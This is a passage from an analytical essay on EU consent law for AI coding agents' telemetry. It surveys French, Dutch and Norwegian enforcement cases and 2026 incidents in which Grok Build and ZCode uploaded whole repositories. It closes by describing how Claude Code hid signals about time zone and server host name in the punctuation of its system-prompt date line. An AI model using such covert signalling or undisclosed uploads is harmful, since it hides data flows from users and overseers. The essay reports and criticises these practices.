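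Supporters of strict consent rules respond to prompt fatigue by calling for better prompts. On That Privacy Guy, Hanff says websites should not ask about strictly necessary cookies and should load nothing else until the visitor agrees. Many banners instead show a ticked "necessary" box that nobody can untick. An agent following Hanff's principle would ask only about extras such as usage statistics. Jenkins and colleagues suggest prompting users only when an agent departs from its expected path, with authentication for the most sensitive decisions, but they don't know where to set the threshold.

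Hanff takes his principle too far when he says a website must not store a refusal. His reason is that the absence of a cookie already shows that the visitor hasn't agreed. But a site that can't store a refusal has to ask again at every visit or stop asking altogether, and the same would be true of an agent at every launch. It would be more sensible to treat a saved "no" as a setting the user requested.

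CCIA, an industry group, calls for less consent fatigue in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), but it opposes both mandatory consent through browsers and a six-month ban on asking again, either of which could reduce the number of prompts. Lewiatan objects that the browser mechanism could create new digital gatekeepers. That is a reasonable concern about competition, but it doesn't help users who are tired of prompts.

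Published lists and audits would be useful even where consent works, because someone who agrees to a description of an agent usually can't check whether it is accurate. But Article 5(3) has no exemption for makers that disclose everything and pass an audit, so these measures can't replace consent under current law. The argument for maker duties is therefore mainly an argument for changing Article 5(3).

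### Where the sides disagree

- What counts as necessary. Critics start from the product as its maker designed it, while the strict side starts from the function the user asked for. The choice matters most for crash reports, usage statistics and automatic updates.

- Whether a maker can justify secrecy. A general notice lets it keep its detection rules private. Some makers may want to hide the fact that they are checking at all, and the abuse argument would have to be much stronger to support that.

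- Who answers for the agent's own choices. If a model opens a file that nobody mentioned, the user set the task, the maker's software sent the contents, and an employer may have put the agent on the laptop. The critics' argument that nobody could foresee the step doesn't settle which of them is responsible for it.

- Whether oversight logs are special. Investigators need records to work out what an agent did, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that the same records can become a form of surveillance. They suggest restricting who can read them and keeping routine data for a different period from evidence of incidents. A maker could argue that logs deserve lighter treatment because they make agents accountable. The strict side can answer that a log on a laptop is stored information like any other, and that Article 5(3) makes no exception for oversight.

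## What decisions against analytics and tracking established

As of early December 2026, no European data protection authority or court appears to have published a decision against the maker of a local agent. The nearest precedents concern websites, phone games and Windows.

Most decisions against analytics and tracking are French. In *Cookie regulation* (2025), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, traces its recent fines to an enforcement plan it began in 2019. Its restricted committee, which decides on penalties, applies Article 82 of the French Data Protection Act, the French version of Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. Article 82 is slightly more lenient than the directive because it still exempts steps that merely "facilitate" a communication, an exemption that EU legislators removed in 2009.

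### One exempt purpose does not cover another

In December 2022 the CNIL fined Microsoft's Irish subsidiary €60 million over its search engine, Bing. According to the CNIL's *Cookies* notice, the site placed a cookie on visitors' devices before they had clicked anything. In the full decision, the CNIL (2022) explains that Microsoft used the cookie, named MUID, to secure the service, measure use of the site and present advertisements. Microsoft mostly waited for consent before using it for advertising, but even without consent it used the cookie to detect fraud against its untargeted advertisements, such as bots clicking on links to inflate the figures.

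An agent maker could use most of Microsoft's defence. The company argued that using one cookie for many purposes spares the device extra reads and writes. It said that users legitimately expect a safe and reliable search engine, and that fighting fraud, malware, disinformation and denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to take a site offline) is an inseparable part of providing one. It also argued that once the cookie was on the device for an essential purpose, only the GDPR governed what Microsoft did with the contents, which would have put the Irish authority in charge.

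The committee rejected the idea that a company could place a cookie for an exempt purpose and then use it for others under the GDPR, because the company would then never have to ask for consent beforehand. A company may use one cookie for several purposes, but each purpose needs consent or its own exemption. Fraud detection did not qualify for an exemption because it benefited Microsoft and its advertisers without affecting the search results, and advertising was not the service that users had requested.

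This bears on the dispute over who defines a service. Microsoft wanted to define it by users' general expectations and its own legal obligations, much as Craddock later proposed to the EDPB. The CNIL instead considered why the person had come to the site.

But the committee expressly left Microsoft's other security purposes undecided. The rapporteur, the CNIL member who presented the case against the company, thought that only protection against denial-of-service attacks could be exempt from consent. The committee did not adopt this view. The decision therefore doesn't show that a check for malware or stolen accounts needs consent.

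Microsoft told reporters that the CNIL's position on advertising fraud would harm French people and businesses, according to The Record's *French data agency fines Microsoft $63 million for Bing cookie violations*, but it complied. The committee had given the company three months to ask for consent, with a penalty of €60,000 per day of delay. In *Closure of the injunction issued against MICROSOFT IRELAND OPERATIONS LIMITED* (2023), the CNIL reports that Microsoft changed the site in time, so that tracking against advertising fraud stays inactive unless the user agrees. Since Microsoft made this change within three months, it is hard to believe that the purposes were inseparable.

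The same limit would apply to the random installation numbers that some agents store. On the CNIL's reasoning, even if the service needs the number, the maker can't also use it to study how often people return unless they consent to that use or it qualifies for an exemption.

In the Bing case, Microsoft had also placed a purely advertising cookie without consent. It blamed human inadvertence and claimed a "right to error". The committee accepted that the placement was unintentional but called it a gross error, which Microsoft had noticed only after the CNIL's inspection. A maker that accidentally ships its agent with a tracking function switched on could expect a similar answer.

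### Identifiers that come with the device

In December 2022, the CNIL fined Voodoo, a French publisher of phone games, €3 million for reading a number that Apple's operating system supplies. This case is the closest of these to one involving a local agent, because Voodoo's software runs on the user's device.

iPhones have two such numbers. The advertising identifier is the same for every app that uses it. The identifier for vendors, or IDFV, is the same only across one publisher's apps, and it lets the publisher follow how people use them. In *Mobile games*, its public notice on the case, the CNIL describes the IDFV as "an essentially technical identifier".

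The full decision, the CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2022-026 du 29 décembre 2022* (2023), describes what happened when inspectors first opened the game Helix Jump. They refused tracking in Apple's own permission window, and the phone then gave Voodoo a string of zeros in place of the advertising identifier. Voodoo next displayed a window stating, in red, that they had turned off advertising tracking, with no button for agreeing to any other form of personalised advertising. The game nevertheless read the IDFV and sent it to advertising domains, along with the phone's model, language, screen brightness, battery level and free memory, the name of the game and the time spent in it.

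Voodoo didn't dispute that it used the IDFV for advertising. It argued that the IDFV reveals much less than Apple's advertising identifier, that people played its games for only about 17 minutes a month, and that the data might not be personal. It called its notice clumsy rather than misleading, and blamed Apple for forcing an awkward consent process on publishers.

The committee answered that following users across one publisher's games still counts as tracking. Its inspectors had seen many requests containing the IDFV within a few minutes of play. The committee held that the IDFV was personal data when combined with the other details. It treated the misleading notice as an aggravating factor because people who had refused tracking would reasonably have believed that none was taking place. The company also had to obtain consent within three months or pay €20,000 a day. The CNIL closed that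 order in July 2023, as it announced in *Mobile games* (2023).

The CNIL's guidelines cover identifiers that an operating system generates, whether or not they are meant for advertising, as well as hardware identifiers such as serial numbers. An agent maker therefore gets no legal advantage in France by reading a laptop's serial number instead of writing an installation number to disk.

Much of what Voodoo sent looks like ordinary telemetry, such as the device model and free memory, which a developer would want when explaining a crash. Voodoo's notice mentioned collecting technical data to improve the games and fix problems, but the committee didn't rule on that purpose. It found a breach only in the use of the identifier for advertising. The case is strong authority that the rule covers device identifiers, but it does little to settle whether crash reports need consent.

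### Default settings and refusals

The CNIL fined Apple €8 million on the same day it fined Voodoo. According to the CNIL's *Advertising ID* (2023), version 14.6 of the iPhone's operating system automatically read identifiers when a user visited the App Store, partly to personalise the advertisements there. Apple had turned the advertising setting on by default and left it out of the phone's initial setup. To turn it off, a user had to open the settings, then the privacy menu, then a section on Apple's advertising.

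Apple's setting was on by default, like the pre-ticked box in Planet49, and the CNIL held that such a setting could not produce prior consent. It also held that the App Store didn't strictly need identifiers used for advertising. Apple said it would appeal and that the CNIL had previously recognised that its App Store search advertisements put privacy first, according to Engadget's *Apple fined $8.5 million in France over targeted App Store ads*. The fine was fairly low partly because the conduct was limited to the App Store and Apple had since corrected it.

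By the same reasoning, users don't consent to any usage metrics or error logs that Article 5(3) covers just by leaving Claude Code's default settings unchanged, although Anthropic may still be exempt from needing consent.

Asking users for consent isn't enough if refusing takes more effort than accepting. Bing's visitors could accept all cookies with one click but needed two to refuse them, until Microsoft added a "Refuse All" button in March 2022. The committee thought the extra click discouraged people from refusing and so infringed their freedom of consent. In *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025), the CNIL reports that until October 2023 Google also made it harder for people creating an account to refuse cookies for personalised advertising than to accept them.

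In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million, of which €200 million fell on the US company and €125 million on its Irish subsidiary. The fine covered a cookie breach affecting more than 74 million accounts, but also the insertion of advertisements between people's emails in Gmail, which broke a separate French rule on electronic marketing. The total therefore doesn't show the penalty for the cookie breach alone. Google had changed the look of the Gmail advertisements and made refusing personalised advertising cookies as easy as accepting them, but the CNIL held that neither change cured the breach. It also found Google negligent because it had already fined the company over cookies in 2020 and 2021.

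Google's new button still left people uninformed because Google didn't make clear that they had to accept advertising cookies to use its services. They could choose between personalised and generic advertising, but both involved cookies. The CNIL accepted that a company may make access depend on advertising cookies if it presents the alternatives evenly and people understand the consequences.

Planet49 left a related question open, and the CNIL's position gives agent makers some room. A maker that refuses to run its agent without telemetry might be able to defend this in France if it explains the condition before the user accepts. However, Google's cookies helped pay for free services, so someone who already pays a monthly subscription for an agent could object more convincingly that the maker does not need to demand data as well.

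The online clothing retailer Shein offered a "Reject all" button on its website, but when inspectors refused cookies in August 2023, the site placed new ones and continued to read existing ones. It had also placed cookies before visitors made any choice, and its banners didn't explain the advertising purpose. According to the CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025), Shein's Irish subsidiary was fined €150 million, and the site averaged 12 million visitors a month from France. Shein corrected the website during the proceedings, so the CNIL issued no compliance order. The company was appealing, according to Snoeck's *France imposes record fine of 150 million euros on Shein* (2025).

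For an agent, the equivalent of Shein's button is a telemetry switch. If the user turns it off, the program should stop reading the identifier it wrote earlier, as well as writing new ones. OpenClaw's "do not track" setting leaves the daily update check running. This is less serious, because checking for a new version needn't involve tracking anyone, but the setting still does less than its name implies.

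The CNIL has won earlier appeals. In January 2022 the Conseil d'État (2022), France's highest administrative court, ruled that earlier cookie fines on Google were not disproportionate. Google's search page had automatically installed seven cookies, four of them solely for advertising. The same court upheld a €40 million fine on the advertising company Criteo in March 2026, although PPC Land (2026) reports that privacy lawyers disagree about the evidence the court accepted for the full amount.

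### Windows 10 telemetry

The cookie cases contain little about data that helps a maker repair and improve its software. Regulators examined the collection of such data after Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015.

The CNIL carried out seven online checks in 2016 and served Microsoft with a formal notice, an order to comply within three months, on 30 June. Microsoft was recording every app users downloaded and installed, and the time spent on each, to identify problems and improve its products. Fortune (2016) quotes the CNIL's conclusion that these data "are not necessary for the operation of the service". CMS's *Windows 10 CNIL issues Microsoft with formal notice* lists six breaches and says that even the "basic" installation collected too much.

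According to the law firm Hunton, the CNIL based its telemetry finding against Microsoft on the requirement that personal data be relevant and not excessive for their purpose. The GDPR's equivalent is now data minimisation. Unlike the cookie cases, the telemetry finding therefore didn't depend on whether the company had stored or read something on the device without consent.

The CNIL closed its case against Microsoft in June 2017, satisfied with the company's corrections (Jacob, 2017, *Windows 10*). Microsoft had cut the volume of data collected at the basic telemetry level by almost half. According to Neowin, the CNIL accepted that the rest was needed to keep the system and its applications working properly. BIIA reports that Microsoft also changed the installer so that users had to choose whether to activate the advertising identifier before they could finish installation.

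This is probably the most helpful precedent for agent makers, because the CNIL allowed some telemetry to continue as a basic function of the software. But the CNIL was judging whether the data collection was excessive under pre-GDPR law, and a company can pass that test and still need consent under Article 5(3). The CNIL also found that product improvement was not a sufficient reason to record which apps people used and for how long. An agent that reported every program it found on a laptop would face the same objection.

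The Dutch data protection authority focused on what users understood. In October 2017 it published findings on Windows 10 Home and Pro, which ran on more than four million active devices in the Netherlands. Under the default settings, Microsoft continuously collected data about app use and about web browsing in Edge. The authority's deputy chairman, Wilbert Tomesen, said that Windows "follows just about every step you take on your computer" (DutchNews.nl, *Dutch privacy watchdog says Windows 10 breaks Dutch law*, 2017). *Windows 10 Runs Afoul of Dutch Privacy Regulations* (Mackie, 2017) reports that users could not give valid consent through the settings because Microsoft explained the data collection poorly.

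According to *The Netherlands Finds Microsoft in Violation of Privacy Law*, the Dutch authority also found that an update did not always preserve the privacy settings users had already chosen. This matters for agents, which may update themselves often, because users have very little control if their choices last only until the next update.

Microsoft publicly disputed many of the findings but told the Dutch authority that it wanted to end all violations. Some of the changes also applied outside Europe. Microsoft removed the "Express" installation option and introduced five privacy settings, one of them for diagnostics. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which worked with the Dutch authority, still doubted that the new settings obtained meaningful consent. Microsoft then moved to opt-in consent, according to the office's *Microsoft to obtain opt-in consent, enhance transparency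 for Windows 10 privacy settings*.

The Dutch authority later found that Microsoft had kept its agreements and that the changes had brought real improvements, but it also discovered that the company was remotely collecting other data, according to IT Pro's *Dutch data regulator warns Windows 10 still breaches user privacy*. Neither the French nor the Dutch authority fined Microsoft over Windows telemetry, and there appears to have been no later European fine for software telemetry alone.

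### Relying on another company's consent

In the newest large decision, on 2 October 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr NOK 92 million (about €8.5 million). Xandr, an advertising technology company that Microsoft bought in 2022, had received data from someone else's app. Chen (2026), in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*, calls the penalty a record. This must mean a Norwegian record, because the French fines on Google and Shein were many times larger.

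Xandr took part in real-time bidding, a rapid automated auction in which advertisers compete to show an advertisement to a particular person. Some of those people were using Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, Xandr processed at least their advertising identifiers, their IP addresses and the fact that they used Grindr. The Norwegian authority held that the fact that someone uses Grindr is enough to count as data about sexual orientation, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data.

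The fine was based on the GDPR, not Article 5(3). Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that obtaining consent was Grindr's job. But the authority found that Xandr was a joint controller because it had made its own decisions about the data and profited from them, and that the consent Grindr had obtained was invalid. Each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers what it does. The authority also found that Xandr had deleted documentation about the processing while it knew it was under investigation. Xandr could appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*).

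Agents often send data to outside companies, for example to log errors. An outside company that only follows the instructions of the agent's maker is in a better legal position than Xandr was. If it also used the error reports to improve its own products, it would start to resemble a joint controller, and a clause in its contract with the maker wouldn't relieve it of the duty to check users' consent.

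The Norwegian reasoning also makes the old Windows findings look more serious. Even a technical record such as a list of installed apps reveals something about a person's sexual orientation if it includes Grindr. An agent's telemetry could reveal similarly sensitive information by reporting the names of folders or of the services the agent connects to.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

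People don't open a search engine or a phone game to see advertisements, so the CNIL could usually decide in a few sentences whether the tracking was necessary. Shein's case was also largely about advertising, although PPC Land reports that the website set both analytics and advertising cookies before consent. An agent maker has a better argument when it collects crash data to keep a program the user requested working. The Windows 10 case is the only one here that tested a similar argument, and the CNIL accepted part of it.

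The size of the fines is an even weaker guide to what makers of AI agents could face. The CNIL repeatedly justified its fines by citing companies' advertising profits and the number of people affected, but an agent maker funded by subscriptions may earn nothing directly from its telemetry. The Norwegian authority based its fine on Xandr's own turnover instead of Microsoft's, which limited the maximum to €20 million.

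The companies in these cases had also decided in advance what their software would read, so an inspector could open Helix Jump, refuse tracking and record the same kind of transmission that other players' phones would send. The same method would work for an agent's telemetry, installer and updater, but it would reveal little about which files a model would open. In none of these cases had the user told the software to find information on the device.

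Investigations are also slow. The Norwegian authority received the complaint against Xandr in January 2020. The complaint concerned conduct that ended that April, but the decision came more than six years later. Shein's fine came two years after the inspection. An authority may therefore rule on a version of an agent that hardly anyone still uses.

Claude Desktop's browser manifests had no advertising purpose and didn't identify anyone, unlike most of the cookies and identifiers in these cases. The Bing decision still supports Hanff insofar as the CNIL defined the service by what the user had requested. However, it doesn't bind the authority in Malta, where he complained, and no authority has yet applied that reasoning to a file of this kind.

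## Telemetry and file uploads: what counts as strictly necessary

An agent's maker may want data to answer the user, keep the program working, or learn how people use it. Whether the maker needs consent depends mostly on the strictly necessary exemption, which the EDPB left out of its 2024 guidelines. The fullest official explanation is still *Opinion 04/2012 on Cookie Consent Exemption* (2012) from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data protection authorities that the EDPB replaced in 2018. The opinion isn't binding, and its examples come from websites, but as Hunton points out, it applies the same analysis to any technology that stores or reads information on a computer or phone.

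### The Working Party's test

The Working Party treats a service as a collection of functions and tests each one separately. Storage or access is exempt if the user took a positive step to request the function and the function would be unavailable without that storage or access. One of its examples is an online newspaper that anyone can read but only logged-in readers can comment on. Commenting may need its own cookies, but a person who only reads the articles hasn't requested that function.

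Data that makes a function faster, cheaper or more reliable isn't strictly necessary if the function would still work without it.

The exemption also applies only for as long as the data is needed. A website may store a login token, the code that shows a user has already logged in, without consent until the browser session ends. Keeping it longer requires consent, because people may return to the site believing they are anonymous. A "remember me" checkbox with a short note about cookies is enough to obtain that consent. Security data, such as records used to detect repeated failed logins, can be kept longer without consent, but only to protect the service the user requested. Scanlon, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, concluded that persistent cookies almost always need consent.

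The opinion is also an early source of the rule that each purpose of a cookie must qualify separately, which the CNIL applied to Bing's cookie. In the Working Party's example, a cookie both remembers a user's preferences and tracks the user. The tracking needs consent even if remembering the preferences doesn't, although one clear request can cover several purposes.

For agents, this rule probably matters most for prompts and files sent to the model. If a maker collects a file both to answer the user and to train future models, only the first purpose is plainly necessary. The maker could argue that only the GDPR applies to training because it happens later, on the maker's own servers, but the CNIL rejected a similar argument from Microsoft about Bing.

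### Eight kinds of agent data

The table applies two readings of "strictly necessary" to the data agents commonly send or store. The strict reading is the Working Party's test. The lenient reading follows Craddock's proposal that providers may define their own service and include maintenance in it. No court has ruled on any of these uses for an agent, so the results are estimates. Feature flags are settings that a maker's server sends to the program to turn functions on or off, sometimes for only some users.

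| Data flow | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and file excerpts sent for an answer | Exempt if the task needs those files | Exempt |
| Login token | Exempt for one session; after that, the user must choose to stay logged in | Exempt until the user logs out |
| Crash report | Needs consent | Probably exempt as maintenance |
| Usage statistics | Need consent | Uncertain; exempt if improving the product counts as part of the service |
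| Installation number | Exempt only if a requested function needs it and the maker uses it for nothing else | Probably exempt |
| Feature flags | Exempt if they run a requested function; experiments need consent | Exempt |
| Update check | Probably exempt for security fixes if it sends little beyond a version number | Exempt |
| Full-project upload | Needs consent unless the user requested a function that needs the whole project | Exempt only as part of a feature that users would expect to work this way |

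The readings mostly agree on the first and last rows. A model on a remote server can't explain code it hasn't received, and few people would expect a request about one file to send the whole project.

The disagreement is clearest for crash reports. A program writes one only after it has failed, so the report can't help with the task the user requested. A maker can answer that the exemption covers what is strictly necessary "in order for the provider" to supply the service, and that no provider can run a service for long without learning how it fails. Bugs would take longer to fix if every user withheld crash reports, though a single user who does so causes no harm.

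The Working Party's test depends only on whether the function works for the individual user, which fits the word "strictly" better. Makers can also meet it fairly easily here, because a program restarting after a crash can prompt the user for permission to send a report. Usage statistics are harder to collect this way, because the people who agree to share them may use the program differently from everyone else, which would make the results misleading.

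The login row shows how a rule written for websites can fit installed software badly. The Working Party worried about people who wrongly think they are anonymous, but someone who opens a coding agent under their own account is unlikely to make that mistake. An authority might therefore accept a token that lasts longer than one session, although the 2012 opinion doesn't provide for this.

An update check has a good claim to the security exemption, because an agent with an unfixed flaw could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. But if the check also sends an installation number so that the maker can count its users, the counting needs its own justification.

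### Whole projects sent to the cloud

Two incidents in 2026 fall under the last row of the table. In both, the agent copied a repository, which is a project folder plus the history of changes kept by the program Git. That history can contain passwords and unreleased work that developers deleted long ago.

The first involved Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes routing version 0.2.93's traffic through a proxy that decrypted it. The test projects contained fake passwords and unique marker phrases, so any phrase in the traffic could be traced to its file.

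Grok sent its model the files it had opened, including an unredacted file of fake passwords. It also sent the whole project to Google Cloud storage through a separate channel. In a test with 12 GB of random files that Grok never read, the model received 192 KB and the storage channel carried 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped recording. In another test, the prompt told Grok to reply "OK" without reading any files. Grok still uploaded the repository, and cereblab rebuilt it from the intercepted data, including its history and a planted file that Grok had no reason to open. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

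These tests prove that the data left the machine and that xAI's servers accepted it but, as cereblab acknowledges, not that xAI trained a model on it. In cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex sent no such copy of the repository, according to The Hacker News (2026).

xAI turned the uploads off from its servers on 13 July, without changing the program on users' machines. Six new tests by cereblab found no further uploads. The company said on X that it keeps no code from business teams with "zero data retention", and that other users could run a command called /privacy to stop retention and delete earlier data. Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". xAI also published the program's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, had seen no official explanation for the uploads. He quotes a user who ran Grok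 in their home folder and reported that it uploaded their SSH keys (which give access to other computers), password manager database, documents and photos.

In September, a developer who was freeing up disk space found something similar in ZCode, a coding app from the Chinese AI company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) reports that the app's data folder contained a 313 MB encrypted archive of a commercial project, with a record of 564 failed upload attempts. ferstar examined the app's code and found that it packed the project, encrypted it and sent it to storage on Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu's server supplied the key that encrypted each archive and kept the only key that could decrypt it.

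A readable list of the archive's contents showed 42,411 files. *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Git's folder made up 86.6% of the archive by size. Git's store of large files accounted for 56.8% of the total and its record of past changes for 29.6%.

The large archive never left ferstar's computer because it exceeded the server's size limit. But the server accepted a public test project of 538 files, so the upload system worked. A second developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated the investigation on his own Mac and found at least one archive marked as accepted, according to Huxiu's *AI编程Agent ZCode被曝自动上传用户项目全历史数据，引发行业隐私安全质疑* (2026).

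Zhipu apologised on the day ferstar published. It said the data came from a code-indexing feature that was on by default and was used for restoring earlier versions and for Repo Wiki, a tool that writes project documentation. The company said Repo Wiki might upload a project to create its pages, but that the server destroyed the data immediately afterwards.

This explanation is incomplete. Huxiu notes that ZCode prepared archives before each prompt and after each task, whether or not anyone wanted a wiki, and that, according to ZCode's own documentation, Repo Wiki didn't read Git history. The release notes from two days before the apology also mentioned reducing the memory used by "repository snapshot uploads", so at least some of Zhipu's engineers knew about the function. Huxiu still thinks careless engineering explains the evidence better than a plan to collect training data, because a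 company that wanted such data would hardly need hundreds of megabytes of cached files.

Zhipu then removed both Repo Wiki and the upload code in version 3.14.0, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026). Zhipu said that a Chinese state research academy had found no data in the storage area, that the security company NSFOCUS had confirmed the deletion, and that it hadn't used the data for training. It hasn't disclosed the full audit reports or whether anyone had opened the archives earlier. Stan's *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (2026) reports that Zhipu also published ZCode's source code without the history of changes. Outsiders can therefore inspect the corrected version but can't trace how the old upload code developed.

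Neither upload seems to meet the Working Party's test. Grok's uploads continued after cereblab's account reached a usage limit and the model stopped answering, and the same version of the program later ran without them. ZCode would still be a coding agent without its upload code. Zhipu has a better argument for users who requested a wiki, but even they may not have needed to send the project's history.

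The failed uploads don't remove the legal problem either, because ZCode still wrote a 313 MB archive to the disk. That is storage under the EDPB's definition, whether or not anything leaves the machine.

### Windows 11's record of coding agents

The maker of the operating system can also collect data about agents. *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools* (Li, 16 November 2026) describes a Windows component that checks the names of programs as they run, looking for coding agents, including Claude, Codex, Copilot and Cursor, and programming tools such as Python. As a test, Li renamed a copy of the Windows command prompt "codex.exe" and ran it, and Windows recorded that Codex had run.

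For each agent, Windows stores only a yes or no, and seems to discard how long the program ran. Li found no prompts or source code in the record. By contrast, the Windows 10 data that the CNIL objected to in 2016 covered every app and how long people spent in it.

Li found the function already active on one virtual machine (a simulated computer) but off in a standard Windows image, so it may not run on every computer. Li concluded that Windows uploads the record to Microsoft, but anoni.net's *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026) points out that the published evidence shows the record waiting in the upload queue and doesn't include a connection that sent it.

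Windows classifies the record as optional diagnostic data. Li found the optional setting already on in a new installation of Windows 11 Home set to the United States, but he didn't test a European installation. Microsoft says people can choose during setup. If European users make a real choice then and learn what the data are for, Microsoft may have consent. A setting that stays on unless the user finds it and turns it off would have the same problem as Apple's advertising setting in the CNIL case.

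Microsoft would struggle to call the record strictly necessary. Its support page tells users who refuse optional data that "your device will be just as secure and will operate normally". On the lenient reading, Microsoft could say that it needs to know which tools developers use to support them, but it hasn't publicly explained the purpose. KIberblick's *Windows 11 meldet Starts von Coding-Agenten* (2026) found no statement from the company the day after Li's post, and on 25 November anoni.net still had no explanation to report.

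### Whether an off switch can replace consent

An off switch can't replace consent where Article 5(3) requires it, because consent has to come first. The law doesn't require a switch where an exemption applies, and offering one can weaken the maker's claim to that exemption. If Claude Code works normally after a user turns off its usage metrics and error logs, those data aren't necessary for that user's work. The maker's best answer is again that it needs reports from enough users, if not from all of them. It would be a pity if makers removed useful switches to protect their claim to an exemption.

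The incidents also show that a setting can easily mislead users. Grok kept uploading after cereblab turned off a setting called "Improve the model". ZCode had two relevant settings, but it packed and uploaded projects even with both turned off. According to Huxiu, one controlled only whether Zhipu could train on the data, and the other only whether its server indexed the data. When ferstar deleted the archive waiting to be uploaded, ZCode made a new one about half an hour later.

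Even xAI's remedy had this flaw. The /privacy command limits what the company keeps, but cereblab found that it doesn't block what the program sends. A feature flag on xAI's servers stopped the uploads, and The Hacker News reports that a later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could turn it back on without an update. In CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), cereblab argues that uploads should be off by default, so that no developer has to opt out to keep code off someone else's server. Musk asked users to keep sharing some data because it helps with debugging. Debugging is a legitimate reason to ask for data, and an opt-in setting would let willing users provide it.

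Windows's switch should work better, since turning off optional data ought to keep the agent record out of the queue, though Li didn't test this. But Microsoft lists a separate report of whether the user is a developer as required data, which users of the Home and Pro editions apparently can't turn off. Microsoft hasn't explained how it decides who is a developer.

### Devices that belong to an employer

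The archive ferstar found contained a commercial project. Huxiu notes that leaks of such code harm employers and clients, although only the developer clicked "agree".

The Working Party repeats the directive's phrase "subscriber or user" without ranking the two, so it doesn't settle whose consent counts. The subscriber is whoever has the contract for the network connection, which may be the employer in the office and the employee at home. Owning the laptop doesn't by itself make the employer the subscriber or the user.

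The employer often decides what data a vendor collects and keeps. xAI's promise not to keep code applied to business teams with zero data retention, while individual subscribers had to run a command to opt out. Microsoft lets organisations turn off all diagnostic data in the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows. An employee who uses a personal agent account for work loses the protection of the employer's contract, often without either noticing.

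The employer can probably request the service on behalf of its staff, because the exemption covers services requested by either the subscriber or the user. So if an employer explicitly requests a report on how each employee uses the agent, the maker could argue that collecting those statistics is strictly necessary to provide it. The GDPR and employment law would still limit the monitoring.

Consent is more difficult when the user is an employee. Employees can't easily refuse their employer, so authorities rarely treat their agreement as freely given. An employer's agreement is better evidence of the company's consent to share its own code than of an employee's consent to share details of their working day. It is safest for a tool's maker to let either the employer or the employee turn off optional data collection, without letting one turn it back on for the other.

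### What would settle the dispute

The Grok Build and ZCode uploads would make poor test cases for ordinary telemetry, because a court could find that an agent doesn't need a project's full history without considering crash reports. A more useful case would involve an installed agent that sends crash reports and basic usage data by default, has no advertising purpose and offers a working setting to turn them off.

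The Court of Justice would then have to decide whether the user or the provider defines the service, and whether necessity depends on one user's task or on keeping the product working for everyone. It might treat crash reports differently from data used to improve the product, since a maker can't fix a crash it doesn't know about but can often improve a product with data from volunteers. It would also have to decide whether the "information society service" includes the program installed on the user's disk or only the model reached over the network. If the installed program isn't included, makers couldn't use the exemption even for crash reports that the court considered necessary.

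The EDPB could answer some of these questions sooner by issuing guidelines on the exemptions, although national courts could disagree with it. Evidence from makers would also help. If some collected crash reports only from users who opted in, comparing how quickly they and their competitors find and fix serious bugs would show how much waiting for consent slows this work.

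## Hidden signals and the duty to inform

Grok Build and ZCode copied whole projects. On some users' computers in the spring of 2026, Claude Code sent only about three bits of information, but it hid them in the punctuation of a sentence about the date. This is a covert signal, meaning information about a user or device that a program sends in a form the user is unlikely to notice. Article 5(3) sets no minimum amount of information, so it can apply even to three bits. It is harder to say whether a maker may check for abuse without consent, and how much it must tell the people it checks.

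### The date line in Claude Code

With each request, Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, which contains instructions and background that users don't normally see. One line of the prompt gives the date. On 30 June 2026, the web developer Thereallo published code from Claude Code version 2.1.196 that changed the punctuation of this line according to the computer's settings (*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, 2026). A Reddit user reported the same finding that day.

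The code did nothing unless someone had set ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to send Claude Code's requests to a server other than Anthropic's own. Companies do this to route requests through a gateway that controls spending or keeps records, and unauthorised resellers do it too. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's usual address, the client sent the ordinary date line, so most users would never have sent a marked one.

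With any other address, the client checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi. It also compared the server's host name with a list of domains and searched the name for keywords such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", the names of Chinese AI labs. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) reports 147 domain entries, including large Chinese companies and services that appeared to resell access to Claude. The first entry was "cn", so every host name ending in ".cn" matched. Anthropic had scrambled the lists to hide them from a plain text search, but anyone who studied the code could easily unscramble them.

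The client then recorded the results in the date line. If the time zone was Chinese, it replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. The results of the two host-name checks determined which of four similar characters it used as the apostrophe in "Today's".

| Host name matches | Apostrophe | Any other time zone | Shanghai or Urumqi time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | ' (U+0027) | Today's date is 2026-06-30 | Today's date is 2026/06/30 |
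| Domain list only | ’ (U+2019) | Today’s date is 2026-06-30 | Today’s date is 2026/06/30 |
| Keyword list only | ʼ (U+02BC) | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30 | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30 |
| Both lists | ʹ (U+02B9) | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30 | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30 |

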